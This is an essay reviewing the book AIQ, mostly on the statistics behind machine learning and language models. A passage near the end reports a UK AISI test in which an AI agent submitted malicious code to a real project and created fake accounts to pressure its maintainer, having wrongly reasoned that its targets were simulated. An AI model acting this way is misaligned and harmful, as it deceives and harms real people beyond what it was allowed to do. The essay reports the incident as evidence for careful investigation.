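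Polson and Sokolov conclude that, rather than search for the right degree, "we just over-parametrise and get a good model for free!" But in the text, they say only that degree 50 beats degree 20, and give no figures to show that it beats degree 5. There is reason to doubt that it does. A curve that passes through every noisy point is wrong at those points by the full amount of the noise, typically 0.3. A degree-5 polynomial has only six coefficients to fit to 20 points, so it averages out much of the noise, reducing the error from noise to 0.3 × √(6/20), or 0.16. It also can't follow the sine curve exactly, which raises the typical error slightly, to about 0.18. This calculation covers only the data points, and the comparison could differ between them. The example shows that a huge model can recover from overfitting, but not that it beats a well-chosen small one.

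They also try to reconcile double descent with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. In Bayesian statistics that preference comes from averaging. To judge a model, a statistician calculates how probable it made the data, averaged over all the parameter values that the prior allows:

P(data given model) = average of P(data given parameters, model) over the prior.

A flexible model can produce many different datasets, so it gives each one less probability. A common approximation penalizes each extra parameter by a factor of √n, where n is the number of observations. With 20 observations, a new coefficient is justified only if it makes the data more than about 4.5 times as probable.

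The approximation makes a polynomial of degree 50 look like a very poor model, but it leaves out the prior on the parameters, which Polson and Sokolov argue resolves the problem. If the prior makes most coefficients likely to be close to zero, the extra ones can barely vary, and a model with 51 coefficients can behave like one with far fewer. Choosing the smallest coefficients that fit the data has much the same effect. Occam's razor still applies, provided that simplicity isn't measured by the number of parameters.

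The argument works, but it weakens the thesis of *AIQ*. Polson and Sokolov concede that classical intuitions about complexity "may not apply" to modern machine learning, so some of the old advice was wrong for these models even if Bayes's rule was not. Engineers also rarely write down a prior for an image network. Its bias toward some solutions over others comes from its design, its starting values and the path gradient descent takes. Bayes's rule can describe that bias once somebody has identified it, but does not explain why it suits photographs.

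Wilson goes further than Polson and Sokolov, arguing that understanding deep learning never required a new theory of prediction. He recommends a flexible model with a mild preference for simple answers, and he too tests polynomials. His penalty grows with the power of x, so the model uses x¹⁵ only if the data strongly support it. Averaged over 100 trials, this 15th-degree polynomial did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial, on simple and complicated curves and with small and large datasets. Polson and Sokolov's text lacks this comparison with a small model, although Wilson's result depends on a penalty he added deliberately. He also notes that a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, can fit random labels and still predict reasonably well, just as neural networks do.

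His mathematical case rests on an inequality of a kind that goes back to the 1980s. Before seeing the data, give each possible rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than 1. If errors run from 0 to 1 and there are n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on examples + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The limit does not depend directly on the number of parameters. If the weight depends on how far the trained network can be compressed, a network that fits in a file of 100,000 bits has a weight of about 2^−100,000. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, its error on new cases is then at most about 19 percentage points higher than on its examples. For a network that needed 10 million bits, the limit would be above 100 percentage points, too high to rule anything out. A network with many parameters can therefore still count as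 simple if it compresses to a small enough file.

Some researchers doubt that the old theory still holds in full. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) says that the random-label result "signals a breakdown of traditional theory" for networks with more parameters than examples. Part of the disagreement is about which theory counts as traditional, since Wilson agrees that the most common textbook measures of flexibility do not explain these networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes a middle position. It says that the older guarantees are correct but too coarse, and that they do not explain why training settles on some perfectly fitting solutions rather than others.

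Wilson's inequality guarantees that a network which fits well and compresses well will predict well, but not that gradient descent will find one. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes problems with other explanations. One popular idea is that good networks sit in "flat" regions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the error. But an engineer can often multiply one layer's parameters by ten and divide the next layer's by ten, which changes the flatness without changing any predictions. Wilson argues persuasively that nothing here contradicts probability theory, and he says he is not claiming that deep learning is fully understood.

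### Where fitted rules fail

Fitting a prediction rule doesn't help when the examples are too few or measure the wrong thing. In BreakerMag's *James Scott Thinks Robots Will Help Us Stop Being So Dumb* (2018), Scott described a professional basketball team that wanted to predict which players would have successful careers. Its representative kept stressing that the team had terabytes of data, but these were interview recordings, psychological profiles and motion capture for just 329 players. Longer recordings would add more data about each player without adding players whose careers could be checked against the predictions.

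Leavitt managed with 25 stars, so the small number cannot be the whole explanation. Her single input nearly determined the output, which was exactly what she wanted to know. Scott said that the team's data were a poor proxy for career success, and preferring simple rules cannot add information missing from the recordings.

Google Flu Trends, which *AIQ* discusses under "model rust", had plenty of data and worked for a while. From 2008, Google estimated the level of flu in the United States from what people typed into its search engine, a week or two sooner than the government could collect reports from doctors. Its engineers had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official figures and kept the 45 that worked best. With so many candidates, some were bound to match by accident. Searches about high-school basketball fitted well because the basketball season coincides with flu season,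 and the engineers had to remove them by hand.

The system missed the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, and in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates reached about twice the official level. The political scientist David Lazer and colleagues reported in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They suspected that changes to Google's search engine, such as suggesting related searches, had altered what people typed. If so, P(flu given search) had changed while the rule still used the old value. Google's engineers could therefore go wrong even when using their rule for its original purpose, whereas Hubble went wrong by applying a rule to the wrong stars. Lazer and colleagues found that adding recent official figures improved the estimates considerably, so this kind of error can be corrected if somebody keeps checking for it.

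The book's other warning is harder to deal with. In 2010 two teams used the same British database of patient records to ask whether bisphosphonates, a group of drugs for weak bones, cause cancer of the oesophagus. Chris Cardwell and colleagues followed about 42,000 people who took the drugs and the same number who did not, and found no significant difference in how often the two groups developed the cancer. Jane Green and colleagues compared each of about 3,000 people who had the cancer with five who did not, and concluded that the drugs raised the risk.

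The two studies' results were more similar than their conclusions. Cardwell's team estimated that users had 1.07 times the risk of non-users, with a plausible range from 0.77 to 1.49. Green's team estimated 1.30, with a range from 1.02 to 1.66. The ranges overlap heavily, but only Green's excludes 1, which would mean no effect. One team estimated P(cancer given drug) and the other P(drug given cancer), but this difference matters little because Bayes's rule links the two. However, Green's patients were observed for longer, and those with ten or more prescriptions had nearly twice the usual risk, so Cardwell's team could have missed an effect that develops slowly.

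Even if the two teams had agreed, they would not have shown that the drugs caused cancer. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, complained in 2018 that deep learning was only curve fitting. A fitted curve gives P(cancer given drug), the cancer rate among people who happen to take the drug, but a doctor needs to know the rate that would result from giving people the drug, which Pearl writes as P(cancer given do(drug)).

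An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Of 10,000 older people, half take a drug, and 4 in 1,000 get cancer whether they take it or not. Of 10,000 younger people, a tenth take it, and 1 in 1,000 get cancer either way. Among the 6,000 users there are 21 cases, or 3.5 per 1,000. Among the 14,000 others there are 29, or about 2.1 per 1,000. The drug does nothing, yet its users have 1.7 times the risk, because more of them are old. The remedy is to calculate the rate within each age group and then average over the whole population:

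P(cancer given do(drug)) = sum over ages of P(cancer given drug, age) × P(age).

This gives 2.5 per 1,000 with the drug and 2.5 without it.

Everything on the right-hand side is an ordinary probability that a computer can estimate from records. The records cannot show that age is, as the formula assumes, the only thing that affects both who takes the drug and who gets cancer. Both teams allowed for age and several other differences, but neither could allow for anything doctors had not recorded. Pearl is therefore right that fitting a curve, however flexible, does not by itself identify causes. His objection is weaker against the broader claim that AI is applied statistics, because statisticians have long dealt with the problem by running randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug. It also matters little for image recognition, since a program can label a cat correctly without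 predicting what would happen if somebody intervened.

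## Language: from Grace Hopper's compiler to large language models

According to *AIQ*, Grace Hopper got computers to accept something like English by writing rules, but researchers later got much further by abandoning the rules and counting words instead.

Hopper programmed the Harvard Mark I during the Second World War and then worked on the UNIVAC. In 1952 she completed a compiler, a program that translates instructions from a form convenient for people into the numerical code a machine runs. Programmers using this first compiler referred to ready-made routines by code number. A few years later, FLOW-MATIC, a language for business data, let them use English words, as in "IF END OF DATA GO TO OPERATION 14".

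Polson and Scott credit Grace Hopper with getting a computer to understand English almost 70 years before their book. Her language FLOW-MATIC came closer to 60 years before it, and "understand" overstates what the computer did. FLOW-MATIC had a small vocabulary, and each statement had exactly one meaning, so programmers had to learn the computer's version of English.

Nobody can restrict ordinary English in this way. The grammar of "I saw the man with the telescope" allows two meanings. People also mumble, break off and make mistakes, so a program that accepts only correct sentences will often fail. Programmers can add a rule for every exception, but the new rules interact with the old ones, a problem that *AIQ* calls "rule bloat".

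### Counting words

To show the alternative, Polson and Scott ask readers to dictate a sentence to their phones. In a passage quoted by the review site Mal Warwick on Books, the sentence is about a weather report that calls for rain "whether or not the reigning queen has an umbrella". The phone will almost surely spell "weather", "whether", "rain" and "reigning" correctly. "There's no meaning involved," they write, "just a rich set of context-specific probabilities".

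Bayes's rule shows how this can work. If the sound depends only on the word spoken, then

P(word given sound and context) = P(sound given word) × P(word given context) / P(sound given context).

"Weather" and "whether" sound the same to most speakers, so only context can distinguish them. Suppose that after "rain" the next word is "weather" with probability 0.002 and "whether" with probability 0.001. A phone that used only the previous word would wrongly choose "weather". But suppose the word after that is "or", which follows "whether" 10 percent of the time and "weather" only 0.5 percent of the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.0001 for "whether or" and 0.00001 for "weather or", so "whether" is ten times as likely.

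Engineers estimated such probabilities by counting short runs of words, known as n-grams. Harvard's CS50, an introductory computing course, explains that a phone suggests the next word from the last few words typed. Longer runs give more context but soon become too rare to count. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, most of which appear in no collection of text. Netflix had the same problem with subscribers who had rated 200 films.

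The solution was similar too. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and training gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. A program trained on text that includes "heavy rain" but never "heavy drizzle" can then give the second phrase a sensible probability. In an invented example with two numbers per word, "king" is (0.9, 0.1), "man" is (0.1, 0.1) and "woman" is (0.1, 0.9). Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives (0.9, 0.9), which is where "queen" should be. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and the arithmetic is only approximate.

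*AIQ* uses Google's word2vec, from 2013, as its example. The idea behind word2vec is older, which fits the book's thesis. *Intelligence is not Artificial* traces it to Gerard Salton's SMART system of 1965 and to Curt Burgess and Kevin Lund, who in 1995 described each word by how often it occurred near every other word. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that one version of word2vec amounts to factorising a table of such counts, so it uses the same mathematics as the film recommenders.

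### Predicting the next word

A large language model extends the phone's method to whole documents. For a text of n words, the definition of conditional probability gives

P(text) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 given word 1) × ... × P(word n given words 1 to n−1).

A model that predicts each next word can therefore give a probability to any text. If it gives the three words of a short text probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, the probability of the whole text is the product, 0.005. As with image networks, the training error is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. Here it is about 5.3, which is also the sum of the errors on the separate words. Gradient descent reduces this error over trillions of words to make the training text as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

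Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who teaches a course on generative AI at Carnegie Mellon, describes large language models as "higher-order parametric Markov models fit by maximum likelihood". A higher-order Markov model predicts the next symbol from a fixed number of earlier ones. Shalizi adds that what computer scientists call "self-supervised training" is the same thing as maximum likelihood.

The history of statistical work on language supports Polson and Scott's claim better than their own example does. In 1913 Andrei Markov analysed 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* to estimate how likely a vowel was to follow a vowel or a consonant. Ronald Fisher described the method of maximum likelihood in 1922. In 1948 Claude Shannon generated imitation English from the probabilities of letters and words. Engineers at IBM applied his approach to speech recognition in the 1970s, so later language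 models descend from his work. Yet the index of *AIQ* has no entry for Markov, and its only entry for Shannon points to the page about a robotic mouse.

The word "parametric" in Shalizi's line leaves room for something new. Markov could fill in his table by counting, but no table can cover contexts of thousands of words, so a neural network has to calculate the probabilities. Nearly all large models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Its main operation, attention, adds information from other words to each word's vector. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the network calculates a score for how relevant each earlier word is to "it". It converts the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If "trophy" scores 2 and "suitcase" scores 0, and the other words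 are ignored for simplicity, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The new vector for "it" then draws mostly on "trophy". Training determines how the network calculates the scores.

The trophy example is also relevant to the claim that no meaning is involved. Antikythera's *Transformers* argues that any sufficiently capable predictor will learn to infer hidden variables that help it predict. Keeping track of who knows what, for instance, helps a predictor continue a detective story well. Although the text contains only words, people chose them because of facts about the world, so a predictor that captures some of those facts will make smaller errors.

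There is now direct evidence that networks represent what a text is about. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe another copy's internal numbers in English, and a third copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The descriptions included traits that a user had only implied, such as their occupation. Whether this counts as meaning depends on the definition, since a text model has never experienced the things it writes about, such as rain. But Polson and Scott offered probabilities as an alternative to meaning, and a network can produce good probabilities by representing what a text is about.

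### Training on rewards

Predicting text is only the first stage of training a large language model. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, such as a correct solution or a program that passes its tests, rather than for matching existing text.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this stage can still be applied probability. They start by showing that reward alone is a poor goal for a language model. If one answer has the highest reward, the best strategy is to give that answer every time, and the model loses its variety. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model:

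average reward − β × average of ln(new probability / original probability).

Both averages are over the answers the new model writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises this quantity gives each answer the probability

original probability × exp(reward/β) / total,

where the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as the submarine search, with the original model as the prior and the reward in place of the evidence. An invented example with three possible answers shows the effect:

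| Answer | Reward | Original model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 1 |

The algebra is correct, but it describes the ideal end of training, which real training only approximates. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view does not explain some regularities in real training runs and gives little guidance on how to set up a run. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts their result but notes that the penalty often changes little compared with stopping the training early. In 2025 ByteDance and Mistral dropped the penalty in DAPO and Magistral, their methods for training reasoning models. Without the penalty, the only posterior the formula gives is the one in the last column of the table.

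Despite the similar algebra, a reward reflects what somebody wants, whereas the failure to find a wreck is evidence about where the wreck is. After the first stage of training, a probability of 0.3 for a word is an estimate of how often writers continue that way, which anyone with enough text can check. After reinforcement learning, it is how often the model will write the word, given what earned rewards. The bank in the fraud example kept its probability of fraud separate from the costs of each mistake. Reinforcement learning mixes probabilities with the value placed on outcomes, so the finished model's probabilities are no longer simply estimates from data.

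When a user puts examples in a prompt, the model's later answers take account of them, although its parameters do not change. Several researchers had proposed that the model was in effect applying Bayes's rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this by checking for a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the examples is irrelevant. Imagining the next example should not, on average, change the learner's prediction for the one after it.

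Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in four tosses, and a Bayesian began by treating every possible bias as equally likely. The probability of heads on the next toss is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3. If the Bayesian imagines that toss landing heads, the probability of heads on the one after it rises to 5/7, and if tails, it falls to 4/7. The weighted average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, which is still 2/3, because imagined tosses contain no information about the coin.

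Falck and colleagues ran such tests on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with simple artificial data. The property held over short imagined sequences, but over longer ones the predictions drifted. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink as it should with more data. Results from 2025 are more mixed. Ritwik Gupta and colleagues found that, with enough coin tosses in the prompt, models updated roughly as Bayes's rule requires, and that most of the error came from bad priors. Linlu Qiu and colleagues found that models updated poorly when they had to infer a user's preferences over several rounds, but improved after training on a Bayesian program's answers, including on tasks outside that training. Training a language model by maximum likelihood therefore does not guarantee that it will follow Bayes's rule.

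### What the network has learned

Language models remain partly mysterious despite Shalizi's one-line description. The training procedure is understood because people wrote it. But nobody wrote the billions of parameters it produces, and an engineer can know how training set them without knowing how they produce a particular answer.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year the team has shifted towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is less useful. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering",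 according to Smith and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The change of course by two leading groups suggests that a complete explanation of how these models work is not close.

Some of the explanations researchers have may be illusory. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a brain scanner appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The researchers had tested many points in the brain without allowing for coincidence. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, testing 10,000 points will produce about ten false alarms. Common interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are random. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against alternatives. Polson and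 Scott could fairly cite this as evidence of their discipline's value, though here statistics is a tool for studying the network, not an account of what is inside it.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he returns to Inception, the image network from *AIQ*. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer, and many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata changed the design but not the size or the training data, and 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. In Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately, and that only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In a similar project he started at OpenAI in 2023,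 researchers could interpret about 1.7 percent.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they found that single neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Even if Cammarata is right, a list of what each neuron responds to would not by itself explain how millions of them together write a proof. But his results suggest that researchers will eventually understand much of what is now mysterious.

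### Smart only in their domains

Polson and Scott wrote that, "for the foreseeable future", smart machines would be smart only in their specific domains. Alexa could read out a recipe but not chop the onions, and a self-driving car could get you to a football match but not referee it. In the same year, Chicago Booth asked Polson whether deep learning had a limit, and he replied, "It seems not, it seems not." One of his examples was a program that had written six chapters of the next *Game of Thrones* novel from the patterns of words in an earlier one.

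Polson could hold both views if he expected separate systems to keep improving, each at its own task. But text is unusual because people write about every other domain, so a model that learns to predict all kinds of text has to learn something about law, cookery and mathematics. *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, an essay about the generation of models that included GPT-3, already described them as showing the "first inklings" of a more general AI.

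In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof together with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The range of other work that general models now handle refutes the 2018 statement, though the proof alone does not, because mathematics is a single domain. The onions are a better example, since physical skills have lagged behind. Polson and Scott were describing the systems of their day, and nothing in the mathematics of probability implied that a prediction rule must be narrow.

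Polson and Scott respond to Elon Musk, who had called AI "our biggest existential threat", by warning readers about the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how plausible something is by the examples that come to mind. With AI, those examples are mostly science fiction villains. The heuristic may explain why some people are afraid, but it does not show that they are wrong. It can also mislead in the other direction, since a reader in 2018 who thought of Alexa would have found it hard to take any danger seriously.

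Polson and Scott also compare worrying about rule by robots to de Havilland worrying about travel to distant galaxies after flying the first commercial jetliner, the Comet, in 1952. They say the company should have worried about policy for the planes already in the air. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because two Comets broke up in flight in 1954 after repeated pressurisation cracked the metal. Although the engineers knew the physics of flight, they had not understood how their own design would fail.

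Both arguments depend on the premise that nobody had "any idea how to create a robot with general intelligence". That was a reasonable judgement about the state of engineering in 2018, but it does not follow from the claim that AI is applied probability, which would be equally true of harmless and dangerous systems.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, shows that AI can go wrong without any robot becoming self-aware. In July 2026, AISI was measuring the hacking skills of AI agents, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In 10 of the 122 runs AISI reviewed, an agent took unauthorised action aimed at real people or organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts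 to press its maintainer to accept it. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the code was not accepted and that AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI later replayed the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

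The case is weak evidence for Musk's fear. The agent was pursuing a task that people had set, and Bot Mutiny quotes AISI as saying that the conditions partly "enabled the behaviour". A rate of 10 runs in 122 on a single hacking challenge also doesn't show how often agents misbehave elsewhere. But the case is strong evidence against the reassurance in *AIQ*. Polson and Scott argued that Alexa could not turn on its owner because all it could do was read recipes. Mythos 5 could write the code, invent the people and compose their messages, and it used those skills against someone outside the test.

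Polson and Scott take some dangers seriously, including job losses, decisions without accountability, biased data, threats to privacy and the power of large technology companies. They support job training and social welfare for people who lose their jobs to technology, and leave open whether a universal basic income is the answer. They reject predictions of a jobless future as "completely unsupported by actual evidence", citing falling jobless claims in America from 2010 to 2017. AI systems were narrow in that period, so applying this evidence to general ones risks the "model rust" the book warns about. Polson sounded less confident in Chicago Booth Magazine's *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?*, where he said self-driving vehicles would probably replace truck drivers one day. He also noted that radiologists still had jobs even though, in his view, AI had overtaken the best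 of them.

Polson and Scott propose "smart policy" as a remedy, but they say little about what it would contain beyond help for displaced workers and vigilance towards large companies. Their comparison with aviation suggests one element: investigating failures and publishing the findings. AISI did this with its own test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation, because its stated reasons may be invalid.
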